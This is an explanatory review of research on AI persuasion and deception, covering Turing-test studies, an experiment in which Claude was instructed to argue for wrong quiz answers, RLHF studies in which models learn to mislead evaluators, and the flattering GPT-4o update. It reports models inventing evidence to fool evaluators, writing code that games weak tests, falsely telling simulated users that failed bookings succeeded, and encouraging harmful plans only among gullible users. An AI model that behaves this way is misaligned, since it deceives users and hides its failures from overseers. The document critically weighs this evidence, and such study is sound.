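Quiz takers became less likely to follow Claude as the quiz went on, mostly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. On those, the likelihood fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question. There was no clear decline when Claude argued for the right answer, which suggests that quiz takers were not simply getting bored with the chat.

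Liu and colleagues also looked at quiz takers who had seen through a false argument, which they defined as staying at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer while the persuader argued against it. After seeing through Claude's argument, people followed its advice 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. After seeing through a human persuader's argument, they followed the advice about as often as before.

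It is unclear why people were more forgiving of other people. They may have seen a person's short wrong answer as an honest mistake, and been more suspicious of a long, fluent argument for something false. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the finding needs replication.

The quiz also made dishonesty unusually easy to notice, because the persuader argued for the wrong answer about half the time. A model that misled someone on one question in fifty would give them far fewer chances to notice.

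### Explanations that mislead

People may find a false verdict harder to dismiss when it comes with reasons. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems and can amplify belief in misinformation*, Danry and colleagues (2024) tested this with true and false news headlines. Participants rated how much they believed a headline, then saw an AI system's verdict on whether it was true, sometimes with an explanation. Some explanations were honest, and others argued for the wrong verdict.

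The deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than the honest ones did, possibly because they could use whatever sounded convincing and weren't limited to the facts. They also raised belief in false headlines, and lowered belief in true ones, more than a wrong verdict without an explanation did.

Explanations were less effective when their logic was invalid, meaning the stated reason would not support the verdict even if true. Readers can notice this flaw without knowing the subject. An invented fact in a valid argument is harder to spot, because the reader has to know or look up the truth.

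### The Turing test as a deception experiment

Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. He based it on a game in which a man pretends to be a woman and a judge must work out who is who. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing asked whether the judge would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. The often-quoted pass mark, with five minutes of questions and a 70 per cent success rate for judges, comes from his separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

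The simplest version of this deception test has only a judge and one partner. *Who are you?* describes an online game of this kind in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats. Players correctly judged whether their partner was a human or a bot 68 per cent of the time overall, but only 60 per cent of the time when the partner was a bot.

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public online version of the test. With the best set of instructions, GPT-4 convinced judges that it was human in 49.7 per cent of games, compared with 20 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 22 per cent for the early chatbot ELIZA. Human participants convinced judges in only 66 per cent of games.

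*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported similar results the following year from a controlled experiment. Judges had five minutes with each partner. They took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, ELIZA 22 per cent and real people 67 per cent.

It is easy to read too much into the 54 per cent figure. Judges did no better than chance when they talked with GPT-4, but they said "human" more often when they talked with a human, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. A two-party result also depends on how suspicious judges are in general, since any machine would pass if every judge believed that every partner was a person.

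### A model and a person side by side

In Turing's own three-party format, the judge questions a human and a machine at the same time, knowing that one is a machine, and has to choose which is the human. General suspicion no longer matters, because a judge who suspects both must still pick one. Judges can also compare the machine with an actual person, not just with their idea of one. In earlier three-party tests, judges had detected older language models more than 90 per cent of the time.

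The main evidence that newer models pass the Turing test is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Jones and Bergen had described the first two experiments in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness, the person the judge questions.

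Judges saw both conversations on a split screen designed to look like a messaging app. They had five minutes and could ask anything. They then chose the one they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The software delayed the models' messages according to their length, so that judges could not identify the models by their speed. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages each.

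Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two sets of instructions. The basic set explained that the model was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and included background such as recent news. The persona set added a character to play, an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B because they did best in a trial of five prompts and seven models.

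The table gives each system's win rate, which is how often judges picked it as the human over the real person.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

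A perfect imitation of a person should win about half the time. GPT-4.5 with the persona won nearly three-quarters of its games, significantly more than half in both groups. Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if judges did no better than chance.

LLaMa's pass among the undergraduates is less certain. It won 49 of 108 games, so its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 55 per cent. The judges may have been slightly able to detect it, but the experiment was too small to confirm this.

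The persona made a large difference. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not significantly outperform ELIZA in either group. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how. On this view, the 73 per cent result was partly due to the skill of the researchers who wrote the prompt.

### What judges asked, and what fooled them

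Judges mostly used the five minutes to chat. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about things like opinions, feelings or experiences in 50 per cent. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent and asked whether the witness was human in 19 per cent.

The judges' reasons for their verdicts followed the same pattern. The most common, at 27 per cent, was the witness's style of writing, such as a typo or casual wording. The flow of the conversation, such as whether a witness kept avoiding questions, came second at 23 per cent. Many judges gave only a feeling as their reason.

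Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful to judges. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because models train on so many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind. Judges did best when they typed nonsense, said something strange, or told the witness to ignore its earlier instructions. Few judges tried these approaches, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway.

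Judges were also more accurate when they picked as the human the witness who didn't know something that any AI would know. To pass, a model therefore has to hide much of its knowledge, whereas most tests of AI require it to show what it knows.

Familiarity with chatbots may not protect people from mistaking them for humans. In the 2023 online test, players who knew more about language models or had played more games were better at detecting the models. In the three-party experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use had a consistent effect.

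### Longer games and other settings

Five minutes is a short time to question two witnesses, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 205 new participants from Prolific. Every game lasted the full 15 minutes, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers tested GPT-5 instead.

Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that with the persona, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of games and LLaMa 56 per cent, while ELIZA won 17 per cent. Judges could not reliably identify the human in fifteen minutes.

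The extra time may still have helped the judges a little. LLaMa's overall win rate was also 56 per cent in the short games, but that figure includes the undergraduates. Among Prolific participants alone, who were more similar to the judges in the longer games, it was 65 per cent, nine points higher than in the longer games. Within the short games, judges who took longer were better at detecting LLaMa, which hints at the same effect. Length may matter less when people only read a conversation and cannot ask questions. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked participants to distinguish real group discussions from simulated ones, and the length of the discussion had no significant effect on their success.

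A Finnish experiment removed the time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the formal language. Thirty-six judges put written questions to a person and the model and compared their answers, in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges picked the human, 16 picked the model and three were undecided.

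The experiment had too few games to rule out that judges have some real ability to detect the model. The result is compatible with a detection rate of about two-thirds in a larger experiment, which would still be far below the 90 per cent rates for older models.

This experiment also bears on Bergen's point about prompts. Segersven and Henttonen gave the model the same description of the game that the human participants had received and asked it to write its own instructions, rather than writing a persona for it. They added only that its answers should be about as long as the human's, which removed length as a possible clue. So a newer model could largely work out how to seem human once someone asked it to.

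Speech seems harder to fake than text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations, and human judges were correct about 73 per cent of the time. Listeners can recognise a synthetic voice by its sound and timing as well as by its words.

### Skilled models or weak judges

A machine can pass a Turing test because it imitates people well or because the judges are bad at detecting machines. ELIZA's results help distinguish these explanations. ELIZA follows simple rules and cannot hold much of a conversation, so an attentive judge should nearly always recognise it as a machine. Yet judges mistook it for a person in 23 per cent of its five-minute games. If every attentive judge recognised it and the rest guessed, nearly half of the verdicts were guesses.

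Weak judging was common, but it cannot explain GPT-4.5's 73 per cent win rate. Guessing moves a win rate towards 50 per cent, never above it. To choose the machine as the human in nearly three games out of four, judges must have noticed real differences between the witnesses and misinterpreted them.

The Finnish experiment shows how this can happen. Segersven and Henttonen sorted 178 individual verdicts by the kind of evidence the judge had used. Judges who relied on language, most often colloquial wording, were wrong more often than right. Half the participants started with this approach. One judge asked the two witnesses what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves, then based the verdict on a missing comma and a slangy word form. Judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes.

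Many people still seem to expect a machine to write formally and correctly, so a model told to write casually seems human to them, while a person who writes carefully looks like the machine. The model's success counts as skill in deceiving, but it depends on what judges currently believe about AI. If people stopped treating slang as a sign of humanity, the same persona would probably fool them less often.

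The result also depends on the human witness, because a model only has to seem more human than one particular stranger, who may be bored or have little to say. The undergraduates were better judges than the Prolific participants. Researchers at UC San Diego suggest that this may be because the students had more in common with each other, such as knowledge of the campus. A judge could ask about the campus, and a fellow student could answer convincingly.

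Specialist judges may be harder to fool for a similar reason. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model could use the slang and state the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The least useful questions in Jones and Bergen's experiments were also about human experience, but those judges didn't have the kind of specialist knowledge that climbers have of climbing.

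Passing a Turing test therefore shows that a model can deceive a particular kind of judge in a particular kind of conversation. That may be enough for fraud, because the targets are mostly ordinary people who, unlike the test's judges, may not suspect that a machine could be involved. But a fraudster also has to obtain something, such as money or a password, and someone who chats happily about the weekend may become much more careful when asked for either.

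### Lying on instruction

All of these models had instructions to mislead. In the quiz, one word in the prompt determined whether Claude argued for the correct answer or the wrong one, and so whether it gave the same person good or bad advice. This fits the definition of strategic deception, but it doesn't show that Claude tends to lie without such an instruction.

The prompt also presented lying as acceptable. It described the exercise as a role-playing game that the partner had consented to, and said that lying was "part of the fun". If the partner asked, Claude had to claim that it was guiding them towards the right answer.

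Liu and colleagues conclude that safety guardrails did not stop the models from deliberately misleading people. This is true, but it is weak evidence that the guardrails failed, because participants knew that the advice might be unhelpful. An actor who plays a liar for a willing audience isn't being dishonest in the usual sense, and a model that refuses to deceive people in general might reasonably agree to do so in this experiment.

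The result is more worrying as evidence about misuse. Someone with bad intentions could write the same prompt and send the model's messages to people who hadn't consented, and the model usually has no way to check. This could happen even if the model would never lie on its own initiative, because the person has the motive and needs only the model's ability to deceive.

The Turing tests also don't measure a model's tendency to lie, because the rules require it to claim to be human. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models", and even the basic prompt included an instruction to convince the judge. To measure that tendency, researchers would have to leave the instruction out and see whether a model still claimed to be human when someone sincerely asked.

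## The view that training on human approval teaches models to mislead

In the quizzes and Turing tests, models misled people because researchers had instructed them to. Some researchers argue that a model can also learn to mislead people without being told to, as a side effect of RLHF. In RLHF, developers reward answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of answers that only look right.

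### From evaluators' errors to misleading answers

The argument starts from how RLHF works. Having people rate every answer during training would cost too much, so developers usually collect a limited set of human ratings and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the language model to score higher with the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between an answer's correctness, its approval by human evaluators and its score in training. Developers want correct answers, but training directly raises only the score, which stands in for approval.

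The next premise is that evaluators make systematic errors. People in a hurry take shortcuts, miss subtle mistakes, and approve answers that are long, assertive or agreeable. If evaluators tend to make the same errors, the reward model learns them too, whereas random errors would add noise without favouring any kind of answer. The language model can then raise its score by exploiting the shared errors, and its wrong answers may become more convincing even though nobody asked it to deceive.

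This can be written as a formula. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *p* the share of correct answers that evaluators approve, and *q* the share of wrong answers that they approve. The overall approval rate is

*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *q*

In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions before training and again afterwards.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 50 |
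| Correct answers approved | 35 | 35 |
| Wrong answers approved | 20 | 30 |
| All answers approved | 55 | 65 |

Approval rises by ten points while accuracy stays at 50 per cent. An approved answer is now less likely to be correct (35 out of 65, down from 35 out of 55), but a developer who looked only at approval would think the model had improved.

The model could also have gained those ten points by getting more answers right. If evaluators still approved 70 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, accuracy would have had to rise from 50 to about 83 per cent. The argument therefore works only if the model can become more convincing more easily than it can become more accurate. This is probably true of some tasks and false of others, and much of the dispute about the evidence is over whether the experiments artificially made it true.

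### Testing the argument with human evaluators

Earlier experiments on misleading models used prompts, training data or rewards that deliberately steered the model towards bad behaviour. Wen and colleagues used two tasks to test whether ordinary RLHF would have the same effect.

The first was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and the wrong one that had tempted the most readers. The model had to pick one and argue for it. The second was APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's unit tests (34 on average), which run the program on sample inputs and check the outputs.

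The researchers trained two small models, Llama 2 7B for the questions and Deepseek-Coder 7B for the programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on human judgements of answers and arguments for this kind of question, and the general one on users' comparisons of answers from two models on the website Chatbot Arena.

The researchers didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests. This reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts (0.63).

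Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then evaluated the answers to the questions. They could consult the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

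| | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues report that correctness barely increased, so their results match the pattern in the invented example. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a change in which questions it failed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time. Careless guessing would have made them wrong about 50 per cent of the time, so the arguments must have led some of them to the wrong answer.

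Error rates rose for between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the setup, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people. The evaluators also put in as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions before and after RLHF, and those who checked programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after it. The programming result is the least certain statistically (p = 0.049) because only ten people took part.

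### How the wrong answers became convincing

Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. One started out in favor of answer A and ended in favor of answer B. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and their logical errors harder to notice. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but it was better at this afterward. On a question about open-access journals, it supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations that included figures for the economic benefits, and an evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree.

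RLHF changed the programs in a similar way. Incorrect programs had more complicated logic and fewer helper functions, the small named parts that make code easier to read. Evaluators who could not follow the code had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. On one problem, the share of official tests that the model's program passed fell from 58.3 per cent before RLHF to 26.8 per cent after it. Yet the earlier program failed the first test that an evaluator wrote, while the later one passed all of the evaluator's tests.

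Wen and colleagues checked whether any further training would cause these changes, whatever the reward, by training the models again and rewarding them only for right answers or programs that passed all the tests. People evaluated a random 160 of the original 250 items for each task. Correctness increased, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose much less than under the original rewards.

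This comparison is good evidence that the imperfect reward caused the problem. The evidence is clearest for programming, where evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better. On the questions, the reward depended only on the model's choice of answer, not on how well it argued. Its explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

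### Missing stories

The strongest criticism of the experiment concerns its training setup. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe rerunning the experiment's code for the questions, intending to build on the work. Their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98 per cent of cases.

They found that the code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86 to 89 per cent of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story.

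The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. By the critics' estimate, accuracy with the general reward was about 52 per cent before RLHF and 50 per cent after, the level of guessing. The model could gain approval only by arguing better for whichever answer it had picked.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup for the general reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before it answered. With the full story, the model could earn its reward by answering correctly, and its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

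Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out deliberately. Real evaluators often lack the time to check a long document, and the reward model was meant to reproduce that weakness. They also pointed out that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. The point about evaluators is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the model itself should be unable to read the story. A developer who wanted correct answers would normally make sure the model could read it.

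The question-answering result is therefore weak evidence about RLHF as companies practise it. It is better evidence that training on approval will produce convincing guesses when a model can't find the right answer and the evaluator can't check the answer it gives. This could still matter for questions at the limits of what a model knows.

Chandna and colleagues did not use human evaluators in their retest, so they left part of the original finding untested. Their repaired model still got 28 per cent of the questions wrong, and people might have found those wrong answers more convincing than before, even if the model had become more accurate overall.

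They also didn't retrain the programming model. They found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. The programming result is therefore the stronger half of the original evidence, despite the small number of evaluators.

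### Whether the evaluators were too weak

An evaluator with three minutes can read only a fraction of a 5,000-token passage. Even before RLHF, the evaluators were wrong on more than 40 per cent of the questions, so they had little accuracy to lose. Experts with an afternoon would presumably have rejected many more of the wrong answers.

Wen and colleagues didn't vary the evaluators' skill or time, so their results can't show how quickly the problem shrinks as evaluation improves. They argue that their limits are generous by industry standards, since raters are often anonymous and untrained and may spend about a minute on each answer. Developers can also help evaluators, for example by having two models debate the answer.

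The artificial programming reward is open to a similar objection, since no company would judge code by its two easiest tests alone. Though crude, the reward imitated fairly well how these evaluators checked code. Their verdicts correlated more closely with it (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49).

### Simulated users and the vulnerable few

Besides using paid evaluators, companies can train models on feedback from users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a chat window, which costs nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how this might affect a model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Carroll later co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues' experiment.

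The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on conversations with simulated users, played by other language models. After each round, they adjusted the model towards replies with a thumbs-up and away from those with a thumbs-down, then repeated the process with the updated model. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only yes-or-no feedback.

The study used four kinds of conversation. In the first, users talked about their problems as they might with a therapist. In the second, they wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. In the third, they asked for advice on a risky choice, such as whether to try smoking, and in the fourth, they asked political questions.

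Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, despite the model's earlier safety training. The model encouraged users who wanted approval for taking drugs or committing theft, and agreed with political opinions however extreme. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or questioned whether they should travel at all. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

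In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. The "gameable" users rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful plans, and their descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others were independent and responded better to sound advice.

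The model learned to encourage harmful plans only among gameable users, even when they made up just 2 per cent of users. Treating everyone the same would have lost it approval from one group or the other, so it earned the most reward by telling them apart. It could tell them apart even when the descriptions did not say that anyone was gullible.

A developer might easily miss this behaviour. A model that misbehaves with 2 per cent of users would do so in about two of 100 randomly sampled conversations. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the therapy model scored no worse than it had before its training on user feedback.

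To prevent the harmful behaviour, Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples to the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, but this had little effect. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. The booking model then stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

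### What simulated users cannot show

No person in this experiment believed a false claim or made a harmful choice. The results show what a model learns from a given pattern of feedback, but not how common that pattern is among real people. The simulation also ended before users could discover a false claim and complain. Someone who hears that a flight is booked may give a thumbs-up at once, then find no ticket the next day and complain.

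The instructions to the simulated users also largely determined which behaviour would earn approval. In the advice conversations, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then tended to rate the model more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. Real users might be less consistent and give fewer clues about how they would respond, which would make the vulnerable ones harder to identify.

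Williams and colleagues reply that their argument holds even if only a small minority of users reward harmful behaviour. This is plausible, but the 2 per cent figure in their simulation was assumed, not measured in any population. Testing the model on real people with addictions, for example, would raise ethical problems.

The simulation does show one reason why feedback from users may be riskier than feedback from paid evaluators. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and the model can adapt to what they reveal. It normally knows nothing about the paid evaluator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general. Chandna and colleagues accept this difference, and their doubts concern paid evaluators.

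### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* connects sycophancy, the usual term for such behaviour, with a model's pursuit of human approval at the expense of better answers.

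OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

OpenAI also relied too heavily on user approval when it decided whether to release the update. In an A/B test, which compares the responses of users given the new version with those of users who have the old one, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the favourable user data.

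OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. Two days later, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

This episode answers the objection that harmful effects of approval appear only in contrived experiments, but it is much weaker evidence about the exact cause. OpenAI made several changes at once, including some to the model's memory of past conversations, and called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs data. It also did not measure whether users came to believe anything false, and people can enjoy flattery without believing it.

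### Deception or plain error

A wrong answer that fools an evaluator may still be an honest mistake. Stricter definitions of deception require the model to have an accurate view of the facts and to cause the false belief deliberately. The question-answering model can't have met the first condition in most cases, because the shortened stories did not contain the answer. It was closer to a student who hasn't read the book and makes up a quotation, which is misleading even though the student doesn't know the right answer.

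Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors with a probe, a small program that looks for patterns in a model's internal activity. The probe had worked almost perfectly on another model, which researchers had trained to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger. On the RLHF-trained programming model, it did little better than guessing. Perhaps the model had no internal record that its program was wrong, though the probe may have looked for the wrong pattern.

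The booking conversations are a clearer case of deception, because the model announced that the booking had succeeded even though its input contained the error message. In the therapy setting, the same model gave good advice to some users and harmful advice to others, depending on what earned approval. This selective behaviour counts as strategic deception when the harmful advice involves false claims.

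Williams and colleagues looked for signs of intent by having a therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often expressed a willingness to manipulate or deceive the user for the user's own benefit. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model produces its answer. A more informative test would let some booking users see the error message. If the model admitted the failure to them and hid it from everyone else, that would show that its false claims depend on what the user can check.

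## The view that laboratory effects overstate influence in the world

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers recruited the judges and paid them to read what a model wrote, so the text did not have to attract readers. Sceptics argue that this is why the measured effects are so large, and that the same models have much less influence on elections and public opinion.

Simon (2026), who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that models can change minds in experiments, but calls this the "easy" part. Simon argues that the difficulty lies in "getting hold of someone's attention in the first place", and that changing a view someone already holds is harder still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that persuasion in studies doesn't translate into persuasion in the world. He calls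 what happens in studies "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed to a long conversation full of information, probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly, and treat the AI as a trusted source by default.

The argument draws on research from before language models. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Campaigns could sometimes shift opinion by contacting voters early, but the shift faded before election day. Two years later, Alexander Coppock and colleagues reported that, in 59 experiments, presidential campaign advertisements moved people's opinion of a candidate by about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale.

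The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that most attempts at mass persuasion fail because people compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well.

Sceptics make four claims: persuasive effects fade, few people would choose a long conversation with a campaign's chatbot, how many people a message reaches matters more than how persuasive it is, and nobody has observed a large effect outside a study. Some of these claims have better evidence than others.

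### How much of the effect lasts

Until 2026, researchers had followed up conversations with AI for only a month or two. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent, and the reduction was still there two months later, according to Linch's *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Forethought, 2026). Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the effects in the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues were weaker but still evident after a month. Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, a Bulgarian summary of a Bloomberg column, reports that opinions were also still changed a month after the large British experiment with 19 models.

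The Yale group's earlier study allows a more exact comparison. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, asked just over 5,000 people about the rights of undocumented immigrants, such as access to lower college tuition. Some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for these rights. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. The researchers chose this video because it had been very persuasive in earlier research. (The study appeared in 2026 in a journal from Cambridge University Press, and press coverage has credited it to Cambridge University, but the researchers work at Yale.)

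A little over half of the chatbot's effect, and of the teacher's, remained five weeks later. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the judges from their three opinion experiments again, and 2,782 of them rated the same policy proposals five to ten months after their conversations (the median was ten).

| Study and persuader | Effect on the day | Effect at follow-up | Time between | Share left |
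|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.363 | 0.206 | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues, teacher on video | 0.349 | 0.196 | 5 weeks | 56% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 10 months (median) | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | 10 months (median) | 5% |

The Yale figures are points on a five-point scale, so only the last column is comparable across the two studies.

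After ten months, the AI's effect was small but still statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The human persuaders' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's lead over them had shrunk to 1.5 points. Judges were about equally likely to return for the follow-up whether they had talked with a person or the AI, so differences in who returned probably don't explain the lead.

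Most of the loss seems to happen early. If an effect lost 43 per cent every five weeks, as Claude's did in the Yale study, less than 1 per cent would remain after ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues found 14 per cent remaining. The two studies used different models and topics, and the confidence interval runs from about 3 to 26 per cent, but even 3 per cent is more than a steady loss would leave. Perhaps some people forget the arguments within weeks and a few change their minds permanently.

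In the fourth experiment, judges could donate to Save the Children. When they made a new decision about donating about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on it. The AI's lead was 1.4 percentage points of the money on offer, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so the AI may have kept a small advantage.

The claim that effects fade is therefore well supported, but it applies to human persuaders at least as much as to models. Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster, because its long, fast messages may have left judges less opportunity to think of objections, and opinions adopted without much thought tend not to last. The AI nevertheless kept at least as large a share of its effect as people did. The remaining effect also makes it less likely that the judges had merely given the answers they thought the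 researchers wanted, since few would keep doing so for months.

The fading of a persuasive effect matters less when the persuader wants only a single act. The money that judges gave on the day of the experiment still went to the charity, and a fraudster needs the victim's trust only until the transfer goes through. Elections fall in between, because the effect must last until people vote, but a campaign can shorten that time by contacting them in the last week.

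### Who would agree to a long conversation

Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections supplied some of the first figures on how often people converse with AI agents outside the laboratory. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, had AI agents text voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, his campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 recipients (1.7 per cent) had a back-and-forth conversation with the agent. Vector Political, a Democratic firm that trains such agents, reported over 35,000 conversations from more than 3 million texts, or about 1.2 per cent.

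Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told CBS News that 10 to 20 per cent of the people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. Tadepalli attributes this figure to a campaign, but it comes from Vector, which sells the service. If the figure held for Parsi's campaign, between 40 and 80 of the 23,000 people would have stayed that long. An hour of texting can also include long pauses, so it may not mean an hour of attention.

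These few people may be very engaged. Santalucia describes a woman who texted with an agent for 30 to 45 minutes, knowing that it was a "digital assistant". She told it about coming to terms with her parents' racism and wrote that she had never shared this with anyone. One vendor's anecdote is weak evidence of how often this happens, and neither the campaign nor the firm measured whether the conversations changed anyone's vote.

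The low reply rates may have more to do with text messages than with AI. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the industry find political texts limited and annoying and doubt AI will improve them, while others expect AI to revolutionise campaigning. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group aligned with the Democrats, told CBS News that some voters who would turn away an organiser at the door may be happy to talk to a chatbot.

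People might also refuse to listen once they know the persuader is a machine. Chen and colleagues tested this by having the chatbot introduce itself as an AI to some participants and as a human to others. It was equally persuasive either way, both on the day and five weeks later. But everyone tested was already in the conversation, so the result doesn't show who would start one. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) adds that the scientific setting may have made the AI seem more neutral than a campaign's chatbot would.

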